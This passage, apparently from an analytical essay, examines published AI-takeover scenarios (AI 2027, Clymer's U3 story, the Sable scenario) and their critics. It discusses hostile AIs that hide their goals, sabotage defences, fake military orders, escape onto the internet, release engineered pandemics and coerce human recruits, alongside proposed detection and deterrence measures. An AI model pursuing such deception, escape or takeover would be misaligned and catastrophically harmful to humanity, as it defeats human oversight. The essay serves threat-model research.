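The calculation depends heavily on the tests. The diseases in *AI 2027* spread without alarming anybody, so if the tests failed to detect them, people would have no reason to isolate and the factor of 3 would disappear. Buterin expected continuous genetic sequencing of the environment to catch a new virus early, even if an attacker released several at once. The calculation also assumes that everyone has the equipment. If the cleaner air reached only the places where half of all infections happen, its factor would drop from 4 to 1.6, and the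 total from 18 to about 7.

Even if the defences failed to stop the disease, they could still change the outcome. If the reproduction number were between 2 and 3, between 480 million and 1.6 billion people would never catch it. Consensus-1 would then have to hunt down as many people as live on a continent, rather than the few in bunkers and submarines. This estimate is for one disease, and the scenario has a dozen, so a real attack of that kind would probably leave fewer people uninfected.

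### Deterrence by likely partial failure

Buterin called an all-out biological war with an AI extremely dangerous, and said that his biological defences would not cover tiny killer drones. But he argued that defenders could deter an attack without being able to win the war. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high probability that its attack would even partly fail should discourage it.

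Deterrence works best on an AI that is comfortable and secure in its position. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI values complete control at 100 and its present position at 95, and that people would destroy it after a failed attack, which it values at 0. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 95 percent. An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might value its present position at only 30, and it would attack at any odds above 30 percent.

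Consensus-1 is comfortable and safe, but it also has little to fear from a failed attack, because it controls the armies and the survivors could do little to harm it. If failure still left it with 90, it would gain by attacking whenever its chance of success was better than even. Buterin's deterrent works only if someone is left who can severely punish a failed attack.

Buterin knew this, and named three preconditions for his defences. Local authorities that the AI does not control must run physical security, including protection against disease and drones. The AI must be unable to hack all of their defences at once. And it must not dominate the flow of information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. Buterin thought the first precondition might or might not be met, depending on what governments choose in the next few years. He was more hopeful about the other two, because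 good AI tools could find software flaws before release and people could have their own AIs to warn them about manipulation.

### If the hostile AIs build the defences

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, conceded part of the point. His gut feeling was that what really happens will be "a lot less... clean" than the scenario, and he could imagine a messy war instead of one decisive biological strike. *AI 2027* kept its ending simple partly to save words. But he still thought humanity's situation would be grim if the first superintelligence were hostile and both its company and the US government trusted it.

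He also argued that local defences might prevent an attack from killing nearly everyone at once, but would not win the war that followed. Even if French power stations and networks resisted every hacking attempt, France would still have to defeat a robot army built by the combined industry of the United States and China. This is a good argument against the hope that surviving the disease is enough. It is a weaker argument against deterrence, because an AI that loses nothing by waiting may prefer not to fight even a war it expects to win.

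Kokotajlo's main objection was that nobody trustworthy would be able to build the defences. Buterin imagined a wearable device that could make and inject protection against any new infection. Kokotajlo replied that by 2029 only the hostile AIs and the companies that depend on them could develop one, and they would sabotage it if that helped their plans. In the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there is no trustworthy second-strongest AI to install the filters.

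The AI safety researcher Abram Demski made the same objection in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post. All the best AIs in the story belong to one coalition, and if a defensive technology would hinder their takeover, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. He thought Buterin's picture needed many more independent centres of power, and was unsure that even hundreds of AI companies would provide them, because all would train their systems with similar methods on similar data. Demski also expected a superintelligence to find a better way of killing people than any humans can think of, in which case a defence against disease might be irrelevant.

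Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeover and rapid AI progress, asked whether an AI could withhold defences without being detected. He suggested that a company ask its AI for the 50 most promising ways to protect people, and separately ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts have an excellent idea that the AI missed, that is some evidence that the AI is holding back, and the company can train it to stop. That training might even remove the AI's hostile goals.

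Kokotajlo thought that an AI could get away with funding many impressive defensive projects while leaving out the ones that would actually stop it, because people would never agree that the omissions proved anything. He compared this to how the public sees OpenAI. Many people want the company to adopt stronger safeguards against concentrated power, but its failure to do so does not convince everyone that it has bad intentions.

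Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, found the analogy too pessimistic because a company's whole staff has far more power over its AI than a few non-profits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that things would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI and insisted on defences, but he was imagining leaders who trusted it and a few worried employees who didn't. Davidson himself doubted that a company would make the effort his test requires. They disagreed more about whether a company's leaders would look for sabotage than about whether it could be detected.

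Some defences are also easier to sabotage than others. An AI could weaken a complicated immune treatment without many people being able to tell. But people already make air filters without a superintelligence's help, and anyone with a cheap particle counter can check that a filter works. Agent-5 would have had no part in making filters installed before 2028. Filters alone, however, would leave measles with a reproduction number of 3 to 4.5, enough to infect at least 94 percent of a population without immunity. They would slow the disease, giving people more time to use the tests and treatments that are easier to sabotage.

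Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about timing. Kokotajlo feared that a friendly AI six months behind the hostile one would lose. Davidson answered that robots and infrastructure take years to roll out, so a six-month delay need not be fatal. The production figures for 2026 support Davidson. If robots take years to build, a hostile AI has to spend those years among people who might build another AI.

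A friendly rival might not exist, though. Finnveden expected several hostile AIs to join forces against humanity and divide the gains, as the American and Chinese AIs do in the story. Davidson pointed out that a single defector could expose the others, and that people could offer it a reward. Finnveden doubted that people would credibly offer enough.

### A newer scenario and newer forecasts

The AI Futures Project has since published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, but it does not replace the race ending. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and they delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and countries can destroy one another's computing power if someone breaks the agreement. This arrangement is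 fairly close to the balance of power that Buterin wanted.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable AI progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that figure to about 75 percent in July. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. It also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

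If they are right, AI will become as capable as the scenario describes roughly on schedule, while factories are still making only tens or hundreds of thousands of humanoids a year. A hostile AI could speed up robot production, as Agent-5 does, but it would depend on human workers in the meantime. If it expected people to discover its goals before the robots were ready, it could not follow the order of events in *AI 2027*. It would have to either attack with human helpers or give up on attacking.

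## Josh Clymer's scenario: disease first, with recruited humans

Josh Clymer's story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025) is the fullest published account of an AI takeover that leaves survivors. Clymer works on AI safety at Redwood Research but wrote the story in a personal capacity. In it, an AI attacks with human helpers because it can't wait until robots are available. A pandemic kills 97 percent of humanity, and the AI rules the remaining 240 million or so people.

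Clymer called the story his "worst nightmare" and said it was not a prediction. Halfway through, he says he is 22, has not seriously studied biology since school, and thinks his guesses about the attack are "probably wildly off". In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 40 percent. He thought events would go roughly as in the story if AI matched people's abilities within about a year and then took over. The dates he chose for the attack have since passed.

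Clymer also asks readers who find a flaw in the plan to remember that a superintelligence would plan better than a blogger could in an afternoon. That is a fair answer to objections about the choice of weapon, but it could excuse any gap in any story. Clymer himself disliked that kind of answer and wrote out the ending partly to avoid it. The steps most worth testing are those where time, workers and materials would limit even a very clever attacker.

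### Why the AI attacks without a robot army

The AI, U3, belongs to OpenEye, a fictional American company. It hides its goals while its research speed rises from ten to a hundred times that of a top human expert. In March 2026 it secretly takes control of OpenEye's data centres, and within months it is also running in Israel, China and Russia. Another copy escapes onto the internet and earns enough money to buy the equivalent of 10,000 advanced AI chips.

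Consensus-1, the AI in *AI 2027*, can wait for robots because no rival AI is left to stop it. U3 has several rivals. OpenEye's closest American competitors are four months behind, and a Chinese company is seven months behind. Some of their AIs are loyal to their makers, and one, Claudius, accuses U3 of being misaligned. Officials dismiss the warning because companies that are losing a race have an obvious reason to call the leader reckless.

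In the interview, Clymer gave two reasons for U3's hurry. Each day, OpenEye becomes more likely to discover U3's goals and replace it, and new competitors get closer. U3 can't risk waiting until governments put it in charge of their armies, as they do with the AIs in *AI 2027*.

It also has almost no robots. In August 2026 of the story, people still outnumber robots by a million to one, which implies about 8,000 robots worldwide. The real world already had several times as many by then, though most could do little to help U3.

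Clymer described the disease as an "equalizer". People have soldiers, aircraft and satellites, while U3 has very little of its own. If society collapses, people lose most of that advantage, and U3 can try to rebuild industry faster than anyone else. U3 therefore only needs to be better prepared for the collapse than everyone else, which is much easier than being self-sufficient on the day of the attack.

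### The forces that a disease would miss

U3 expects the world to fight back. A disease would not reach submarines at sea, or pilots whose commanders had moved them to shelters in time, and the surviving forces could bomb U3's first factories.

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*, the US Navy has 14 ballistic missile submarines with 20 missiles each, and eight to ten of them are on patrol at any time, which keeps 160 to 200 missiles out of reach of an outbreak on land. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimated that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide were on high alert on ballistic missiles in January 2026, nearly all of them American or Russian. China had about 620 warheads but normally stored most of them apart from their missiles. A country that does this needs healthy staff on land before it can use them.

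A submarine crew might survive without knowing what had happened. In March 2020 a retired French admiral said crews at sea would probably hear about COVID-19 only in the last two days of their mission, according to The National's *Do they know about coronavirus 20,000 leagues under the sea*. Not knowing protects a crew's concentration, but the crew then depends on somebody on land to identify the enemy and send an order. Food limits how long the crew can wait. American missile submarines usually stay out for around eleven weeks, so those at sea when the outbreak began would have to resupply within three months.

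### The staged war

U3 tries to weaken these forces before it releases the disease. It plants false evidence that convinces the CIA that China will invade Taiwan within three months, and convinces China's leaders that the United States is about to attack their AI industry. Then it fakes an order to an American warship, which fires on a Chinese base. The president decides that admitting the mistake would be worse than fighting, and Congress authorises force. Within two weeks both countries have used up most of their conventional long-range missiles.

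Two weeks is fast, but not absurd. *Last Rounds?* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, examined American munitions stocks after 39 days of air war with Iran. The United States had fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles and around 1,100 long-range missiles from aircraft. It may have used more than half of its pre-war stock of four of the seven important types of munition. Rebuilding the stocks would take one to four years, and even before the fighting they were too small for a war with China. Wargames cited in Brookings' *Why lower munitions stocks won’t undercut deterrence of China* suggest that Chinese missiles could exhaust American munitions within weeks in a war over Taiwan.

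The United States would still have other weapons after running out of long-range missiles. CSIS noted that it has plenty of guided bombs that cost less than $100,000 and carry the same 1,000-pound payload as a $2.6 million missile. Aircraft have to fly much closer to drop them, which is dangerous against Chinese air defences but might be feasible against a new base in a remote area. The war in the story also damages airbases, which would probably matter more than the shortage of missiles.

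U3 hopes for a nuclear exchange, but officials on both sides find the start of the war suspicious and hold back, so the nuclear weapons remain. The plan also has a drawback for U3 that Clymer doesn't discuss. Countries at war disperse their forces and move their leaders to protected places, which would help against a pandemic.

### From the first patients to the last 3 percent

Clymer's dates for the war and the outbreak conflict. He has the war start in July 2026 and the outbreak follow two weeks later, but he also dates the outbreak to June. The order of events and the gaps between them are clearer than the dates.

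| Time | Events in the story |
|---|---|
| First reports | Hundreds of patients have fatal illnesses in 30 large cities |
| Next day | Thousands of people are ill, and broadcasters say the disease looks engineered |
| Within days | Shops are empty, most countries lock down, and the US and China agree an emergency treaty |
| Within a month | Most remote workers have stopped working, and hospitals are running out of room |
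| Later, at no stated date | 20 percent of humanity is dead, and U3 makes governments an offer |
| Two weeks after that | Forecasters expect 50 percent to be dead |
| January 2027 | 3 percent of humanity is alive |

The recognition delay is very short once patients appear, since people understand within about a day that somebody has attacked them. They don't know who. The first suspicion falls on the war, but the treaty shows that both governments soon drop it and consider that the enemy may not be human. They learn the attacker's identity only when U3 reveals it. (The real rules for attributing an outbreak come later, with what governments could do.)

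A reader of Clymer's story objected that if a terrible disease appeared from nowhere, everyone would suspect superintelligent AI and an enraged public would destroy it. This is plausible, since a whistleblower in the story has already accused OpenEye of building an uncontrollable AI. Governments that suspected AI in general could shut down every large data centre without knowing which system was responsible. But they would lose their best tool for finding a treatment, and the shutdown would hurt U3 far less than an earlier one, because by then U3 has hardware at its own bases.

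The two death tolls give a rough idea of how much time governments had before the offer. Deaths rise from 20 to 50 percent of the population in 14 days, which is a factor of 2.5. The base-2 logarithm of a factor is the number of doublings it contains, so:

log₂(2.5) ≈ 1.32 doublings

14 days ÷ 1.32 ≈ 10.6 days per doubling

Going from 1 percent dead to 20 percent is a 20-fold increase, or about 4.32 doublings, which takes 46 days at 10.6 days per doubling. On this estimate, 1 percent of humanity had died about six and a half weeks before U3 made its offer. That is 80 million people, roughly the death toll of the Second World War.

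Deaths can't keep doubling at a constant rate, because an epidemic slows down as it runs out of people to infect. At a constant rate, everybody would be dead less than eleven days after deaths reached 50 percent. If growth was already slowing between 20 and 50 percent, it must have been faster before. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same two points that levels off at 97 percent puts the point when 1 percent of people had died about 32 days before the offer, two weeks later than the constant-rate calculation does.

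Neither curve fits the first month. Starting from 1,000 deaths, the S-shaped curve would take almost five months to reach 20 percent, and only about 20,000 people would have died after 30 days, which would not fill the world's hospitals. The early growth in the story must be much faster, which makes some sense because the outbreak begins in many cities at once. The jump from hundreds of patients to thousands in a day would mostly come from people already infected falling ill or reaching a doctor. Clymer's figure of 50 percent is only a forecast within the story, and hunger would later add deaths unrelated to the rate of infection.

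Even so, governments probably have about a month between the first 1 percent of deaths and the offer. They know they are under attack, at least 80 percent of their people are alive, and they still have nuclear weapons. That is a fairly long time to respond by the standards of AI takeover stories, but they have no target to attack.

### The offer, the split and the retaliation

When a fifth of humanity is dead and countries are falling apart, U3 contacts the heads of state in their shelters. The disease has also ruined farmland, so U3 offers vaccines and disease-resistant crops in exchange for surrender. Carl Shulman's account of a takeover relies on a similar bargain.

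Some governments refuse on principle or because they don't trust the AI that is killing their people. The United States and China ignore the offer. Others see no alternative, and Russia accepts after its experts confirm that the samples work. U3's soldiers then fasten an explosive around the Russian president's neck.

The United States and China respond by firing nuclear missiles at Russian cities, destroying much of the country's infrastructure. They also search satellite images for camps that appeared in recent months and fire their few remaining long-range missiles at them, but many of the camps are decoys. U3 disables satellites and keeps moving people and equipment. It gradually gains an advantage because its enemies can no longer repair their losses.

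U3 may not gain by making the offer. Until then nobody knows whom to attack, and according to the forecast another two weeks of silence would leave half of humanity dead and the survivors less able to retaliate. By making the offer, U3 gives up its anonymity and gains Russia, which its enemies promptly bomb. A government considering surrender would have to weigh this too, because the offer can save its people from the disease but not from American submarines. The offer should therefore be less attractive while other nuclear powers hold out.

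But the offer splits the countries that could have fought U3 together. Retaliatory nuclear strikes on Russian cities kill Russians, while U3 can keep running at other sites. The story might have ended differently if the two governments had fired those missiles at data centres and confirmed bases, although they would have needed to know where to aim.

### Keeping the recruits loyal

U3 relies on humans to act for it throughout. Before the attack, many of them believe they work for ordinary companies. U3 also picks criminal groups and cult leaders that it can easily manipulate, and gives them vaccines or protective suits in advance. Once society is collapsing, it promises to save them if they help it build a better world. They move to its bases and make radios, cameras, vaccines and protective suits. U3 watches and listens to everything they do, and anyone who talks of rebellion disappears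 by the next morning.

In her conversation with Lee, Cotra described a similar arrangement, in which an AI directs unskilled workers through earpieces and head-mounted cameras. Lee thought this could work in principle a decade or more before robots could replace people, but he hoped people would not put up with it. Under normal conditions they probably wouldn't, but U3's recruits can choose only between the base and a starving, infected world outside, and most people would choose the base.

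That hold weakens with time, because U3 can't take back a vaccine. A vaccinated recruit who can also get food no longer depends on U3 for survival, and may have lost family to the disease. U3 could keep control by rationing food or by convincing people that it had no choice. Its soldiers later tell survivors that other AIs with colder goals would have attacked anyway, which Clymer calls partly true.

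An organised revolt would be difficult because U3 might be able to watch every recruit closely at all times, which no secret police has ever managed. But until U3 has enough robots, it would need other recruits to arrest the rebels. Sabotage would also be harder to punish than open rebellion, because a worker who ruins a part on purpose looks much like one who has never made that part before. Inexperience would be common, since U3 chose recruits who were easy to manipulate, and few of them will know how to run a factory.

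The most dangerous time for U3 may come earlier, in the first days of the outbreak. Members of criminal groups all over the world would notice that somebody had protected them against a disease nobody else had heard of. Some would want to sell that information or would be horrified, and one credible witness could give governments the target they lack. In Clymer's scenario, none of the recruits comes forward. That is believable with a handful of carefully chosen people, but the chance of a leak grows with every recruit, and U3 needs enough to staff bases on every major continent.

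### Rebuilding industry under attack

One comment on Clymer's story objects that 3 percent of humanity could not maintain the industry that U3 needs, so U3 would soon stop working. There are enough survivors in number, since 240 million is several times the tens of millions of workers that Cotra and Lee think today's AI systems need. But the survivors are hungry, live alone or in small groups, and include engineers only by chance.

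U3 prepares for this by filling its bases with batteries, AI hardware, construction machinery, manufacturing equipment and weapons before the attack, which solves the problem for a while. A cluster of 10,000 advanced chips needs perhaps 10 to 15 megawatts, which a small power station could supply. U3 would still run on such a cluster, though more slowly than it did in OpenEye's data centres.

Making new equipment is much slower. Damon Binder calculated for AI Frontiers that an automated economy would eventually double about once a year, but growth would be slower at first. If human-level AI arrived in today's intact economy, total production would take several years to double, and electricity generation would take about four. Machine tools would be scarce from the start. Binder assumed no superintelligence and no new technology, so U3 should do better than his figures in some respects, but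 it also starts with ruined power grids and is under attack.

The same delay applies to weapons. According to CSIS, the first missile from a new American order has historically taken about 24 months to arrive, and recently 36 months or more. U3 would avoid the paperwork but would still need specialised parts. A besieged base could more realistically make cheap drones. The United States recently copied an Iranian design that costs about $35,000 and flies roughly 500 miles, though with a small warhead. In the first months, U3 would have to fight mostly with stored weapons and simple new ones like these drones.

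That may still be enough, because U3's enemies are losing capacity even faster. Their soldiers are dying, their supply of spare parts has stopped and the people who could repair their aircraft are dead or in hiding. Clymer writes that U3's supply chains grow stronger every day during this fighting, which is hard to believe. It is more plausible that U3's industry barely grows and breaks down more slowly than everyone else's, which would lead to the same result.

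The scenario's long-run schedule is less extreme than its fighting. U3 is building nuclear power plants by 2029, and robots outnumber human workers in 2031, about four years after the low point. In Binder's model, robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, but that model starts with the whole world's factories.

### What happens to the other AIs

The rival AIs cause U3 to attack early, but they hardly appear once the disease spreads. U3 has replaced some of them with copies that share its goals and left others alone because their data centres were too well defended. At least some of those it left alone should be loyal to people and able to do years of medical research in weeks, yet no government gets a treatment from them.

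The collapse itself might shut down rival AIs, since those running in ordinary data centres would lose power when the grid failed, whereas U3 has batteries and its own sites. But data centres would not all fail on the first day, and a country with its own army could keep one running for as long as it had fuel. The American government would have difficulty deciding which AI to trust. OpenEye's defence arm works with about thirty teams across the government and its contractors, so officials looking for help against the disease might well ask U3.

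Clymer was more hopeful about loyal AIs in the interview than in the story. He expected a mixture of aligned and misaligned systems, and thought that developers who tried hard could make misalignment much less likely. Loyal AIs could then help intelligence agencies watch for an AI that was secretly preparing a biological weapon. Cotra similarly suggested in Planned Obsolescence that a present-day AI trying to take over would have to take steps towards self-sufficiency, and that people could look for them. U3's bases are such a step. Analysts find suspicious camps in satellite images after the attack, so anyone who knew what to look for could have found evidence before it.

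### The survivors under glass

By January 2027 the fighting is mostly over. U3's human soldiers collect survivors from the empty towns, and industry recovers under the AI's direction. Once robots outnumber the workers in 2031, U3 no longer needs people and could kill the rest.

The AI spares the survivors because a "grain of morality" remains from its original training, and because keeping them alive takes very few of its resources. It builds large glass domes to protect them from the ruined environment and rising temperature outside. Inside, people have gardens and robotic servants, and some learn to enjoy life again. Others keep going over the days before the attack, looking for something that might have stopped it.

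U3 keeps the survivors only because of that grain of morality. Nothing they do forces it to, and by 2031 they have no weapons or useful skills to bargain with. U3 did need their labour for the four years before that, but in Clymer's scenario nobody refuses to work.

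## The Sable scenario: a slow pandemic that makes people depend on the AI

Sable, the AI in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), takes over without ever revealing itself, unlike the AI in Clymer's story, which has to reveal itself before anyone can surrender to it. Sable starts a pandemic and provides the treatments, and people hand it more and more of the economy to keep the emergency under control. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their story takes up the three chapters of Part II.

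SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the plot. A company called Galvanic releases Sable to businesses, not knowing that it has learned to hide its plans. One copy escapes, coordinates the others and secretly replaces Sable-mini, a smaller version that Galvanic then offers to the public. For two months, copies of Sable-mini collect money and human helpers. Three months later, Sable's main worry is that somebody will build a rival AI. It can sabotage other companies, but it can't reach some military laboratories whose networks are cut off from the outside.

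Sable therefore tries to weaken human control while keeping power stations and factories running. It chooses a virus that at first causes only a mild cold. According to a passage Scott Alexander quotes in his review on Astral Codex Ten, each infected person develops an average of twelve kinds of cancer about a month later. Existing drugs treat only eight of the twelve, and those drugs are in short supply. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, mentions hundreds of cancers, which does not match the book.

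| Time after the outbreak | What people see | What Sable gains |
|---|---|---|
| First month | Mild colds | Time for the virus to spread |
| After about a month | Cancers, then a worldwide effort to cure them | Nearly all the world's AI chips |
| Six months | 10 percent of humanity is dead | An end to resistance to automation |
| About 18 months | Cancers return despite treatment | Factories that make humanoid workers |
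| About 30 months | AI doctors are still finding new cancers | Less and less need for people |

The last two dates assume that each "year later" in SuperSummary's account counts from the previous event. Adding the five months before the outbreak gives 35 months, which fits the book's placing of Sable's final breakthrough three years after it left the laboratory.

If 10 percent of the world's 8 billion people die over six months, that is 800 million deaths, or about 4.4 million a day, roughly 25 times the normal number from all causes. This is still slow compared with Clymer's pandemic, where forecasters expect 30 percent of humanity to die within two weeks, or about 170 million people a day. At Sable's pace, hospitals and governments are under terrible strain but can go on working.

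### Why Sable avoids a quick kill

Alexander explains that Sable does not try to kill everyone at once because the data centres would fail without people to maintain them. Sable also can't make itself much more intelligent yet, because it has no way yet to build a smarter AI that would keep its goals. Galvanic had the same problem when it built Sable. To solve this, Sable needs more chips and more time, and for now it depends on people for both.

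A disease would normally kill the specialists Sable needs along with everyone else. Sable avoids this by controlling the treatment as well as the disease. In SuperSummary's account, Sable realises that it needs a virus that lets it "choose whom to save". Sable could give a grid engineer an excellent treatment and somebody less useful a mediocre one, and neither patient could tell which they had received.

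Doctors might be able to tell by comparing large numbers of patients. If people who maintain power stations survived far more often than nurses or teachers with the same cancers, the difference would show up in ordinary death records. But governments would probably decide to treat essential workers first themselves, which would produce much the same pattern. To tell the two apart, investigators would have to compare patients who were treated equally early, and do the analysis without Sable's help.

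### How the deaths pay for the robots

Before the pandemic, many people resist replacing workers with AI. After six months, so many workers have died that the resistance ends. Companies replace the dead workers with AI systems that, in Alexander's summary, hardly anyone monitors. Later, factories build humanoid robots to replace workers who have died, and the number of robots grows as more people die.

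A small calculation shows why this makes further deaths affordable to Sable:

spare workers = people + robots − workers needed

Suppose an industry employs 100 people but needs only 80 workers to keep running, which leaves 20 to spare. If 10 people die and 10 robots replace them, the industry still has 20 workers to spare, though only 90 are human. As long as robots replace the dead one for one, the industry will keep running even if the deaths continue until no people are left. If only 5 robots arrive for every 10 deaths, the margin shrinks by 5 each time, and Sable has to slow the deaths to keep the industry running.

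The condition is hard to meet. The world has around 3.6 billion workers, so if they die at the same rate as everybody else, 360 million jobs become vacant in the first six months. Even the factories in *AI 2027*, at their initial rate of a million robots a month, would need 30 years to make that many. Software could fill some of the desk jobs at once, but not the jobs on farms and building sites.

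Sable needs to protect far fewer jobs than that. If 30 million people keep today's AI systems running, which is within the range Cotra guessed, and a tenth of them die, 3 million workers would need replacing. That would take one or two years at the 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière thought possible by the end of 2030. The loop is therefore believable for chips and electricity well before it is for the whole economy.

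Deaths alone might also create too small a labour shortage for this scenario, because they reduce demand as well as the workforce. A country that loses a tenth of its farm workers and a tenth of its population has about as many farm workers per person as before. Illness causes a worse shortage, because people with cancer still eat and use electricity but often can't work, and they need others to look after them. A slow disease with a long and difficult treatment would therefore push people towards automation more strongly than its death toll alone would.

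### Survivors who keep coming back for treatment

During the emergency, people devote every available AI chip to Sable-mini. It analyzes a patient's genome for an hour and proposes an individual cure, and within a week researchers have halved the time. If each patient occupies one chip for an hour, 10 million chips could design cures for 240 million people a day, and for the whole world in about five weeks. Manufacturing billions of different medicines would then delay treatment more than computing would. In the story, robotic factories and a recently developed kind of vaccine make this manufacturing possible.

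The cures do not end the emergency, because the virus keeps changing and people always need new treatments. Alexander writes that society can "just barely stay ahead of it" by deploying AI as fast as possible. This continuing need gives Sable a more durable hold over people than Clymer's U3 has over its vaccinated recruits.

Sable does not hunt down survivors by force while it still needs human workers. RAND found the second stage of a takeover, in which an AI has to reach isolated survivors, very difficult. In this scenario, people travel to clinics themselves, describe their symptoms and hand over their genomes. Those who had successfully hidden from the virus would not need a clinic, but a few remote communities could do little to interfere with Sable, so it can leave them alone until it has become far more powerful.

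### Recognising a pandemic without recognising an attack

Everyone in the story knows there is a pandemic. Because the cancers take a month to appear, the virus has spread around the world before the authorities understand what it does, but they then have more than two years to act. They blame a researcher at the San Francisco institute the virus came from, and police arrest him. He says his AI suggested the work, but in the logs the AI, an open-source model, repeatedly warns him against it.

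Health officials can identify a virus and where it came from without learning that anyone meant it to spread. In this scenario, they conclude that a reckless man released it by accident, so the recognition delay never ends and the response window never opens. The public emergency lasts about thirty months, and nobody acts against the attacker during that time.

Responding to the disease also strengthens Sable, because governments that think the pandemic was an accident give the best available medical AI as many chips as they can find. If they thought it was an attack, they would look for the attacker and try to cut off its resources. Officials who became suspicious would have to decide whether to shut down the system that was treating their own citizens.

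In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal publication Lawfare, Jakub Kraus (2025) found it seriously implausible that a plague could last for years without anybody suspecting an autonomous AI. In the story, intelligence agencies also blame human hackers for Sable's cyberattacks, and there are no meaningful regulations on AI. Kraus thought a world with AI this capable would already have been through job losses, scams and other visible disruptions, and would be more alert.

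The best objection to the pandemic part of the plot is probably that it would draw attention to Sable. Sable hides its ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, to avoid too much attention. But the arrested man tells the police that an AI was involved, and in a world that had argued about dangerous AI for years, at least some investigators would take him seriously.

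But suspicion alone would not persuade governments to give up their main source of cures. Investigators would need strong evidence, and Sable can alter records. The disease also kills many of the people who might help them. AI researchers die in disproportionate numbers because many of them attended a conference in San Francisco as the virus began to spread. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* describes them as Sable's first targets. It is plausible that a few experts would become suspicious and that a government would ignore them while its citizens were dying.

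### From one second to three years

Three years is a long time compared with Yudkowsky's 2022 picture of everyone falling dead within the same second. *Transcript*, the record of a follow-up session to his Bankless interview, quotes a listener's objection that even his doomsday scenario relied on people to make the killing virus, so the AI evidently had a use for them. The Sable story describes how an AI that may need people for a while might stop needing them.

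Yudkowsky and Soares still consider a faster takeover plausible. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they write that they chose an "especially slow and comprehensible" course of events from among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself, and the story could have skipped the pandemic. Once Sable becomes superintelligent, people die out soon afterwards. The book treats deliberate killing as likely, though people might also die because the AI's power plants overheat the planet. The slow pandemic therefore happens while the AI still needs people, and sudden death remains possible afterwards.

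The website's *Resources for Part II* also warns that the scenario "isn't a prediction". Each choice in it may be plausible, but a long series of plausible choices is unlikely to happen exactly as written. The book's coda compares this to playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player, where you can predict that you will lose without knowing which moves it will make. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten or a hundred stories would have been more convincing, and that their case rests on the arguments in Part I.

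That is a reasonable defence against complaints about plot details such as the bagpipes and cults. It works less well against objections that apply to many stories at once. If people would generally notice an AI attack early enough to act, then stories that depend on nobody noticing would fail, however much their details differ. Kraus also draws a precaution from each obstacle that Sable gets past, such as better security at AI companies and laboratories, or cheap AI systems that watch more capable ones for signs of malice.

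Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* that even an enormous effort of this kind would probably fail, because a superintelligence would find another route. They think the realistic time to stop it is before anyone creates it. But Sable is not yet a superintelligence when it releases the virus. It depends on human workers and fears its rivals, so precautions that would be useless against the AI at the end of the book might still help during the pandemic.

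### One AI or many

Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, disliked the Sable story mainly because of how it begins. Sable becomes much more intelligent when it runs on many chips at once, an ability that Galvanic's engineers do not fully understand. Alexander thought this extra assumption conveniently turned a gradual contest among many AIs into a story about a single AI that suddenly becomes dangerous. He also found the hacking and the bioweapon needlessly dramatic, because he expects people to hand the economy to AI for ordinary commercial reasons.

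In *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier (2025) similarly complained that the book hardly defends the idea of such a rapid leap. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on one, and she disagreed. In the discussion under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, she added that the biologists she had asked doubted that this kind of biological engineering would work without many slow experiments. If they are right, Sable would need much longer to prepare, and people would have more time to discover it.

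In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that one system often pulls ahead, as ChatGPT did when it came out. Their best guess is that AI will cross some important threshold, much as humans did and chimpanzees did not. They add that the argument does not require a single leading AI, because several AIs could carry out the same plan together.

Sable's plan can work only if the other capable AIs cooperate with it or nobody lets them run. Otherwise, patients with access to a loyal AI could ask it for a second opinion on their treatment, and governments could ask it who had released the virus. The emergency helps keep rival AIs from running, because developers can't train one while every chip is being used to find cures.

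### The 80,000 Hours video

In March 2026, AI in Context, the YouTube channel of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, released a roughly 40-minute film based on the book. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) calls the film "our spin on that scenario". The host, Aric Floyd, interviewed Soares for five hours, and the film also includes people who disagree with the book.

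AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists what the film changed. In the book, Sable is a single mind spread across 200,000 chips, and it thinks in strings of numbers that people can't read. The film's Sable thinks in text and runs as many separate copies, much like existing AI systems. It also retrains itself directly, whereas the book's Sable influences how Galvanic will train it. The channel wanted to show that a dangerous scenario might not need a major breakthrough in how AI works. This partly answers Alexander's objection, but the separate copies have to stay coordinated for years without any of them revealing the plan.

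The film also simplifies the pandemic, which has several waves in the book. A viewer commenting on the film's announcement, Messinger and Floyd's *New Video* (2026), asked why the virus stopped at 10 percent and how it had held back Sable's competitors. In the book, 10 percent is only the toll after six months, and people are still falling ill two years later.

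## Carl Shulman's account: a cure for those who surrender

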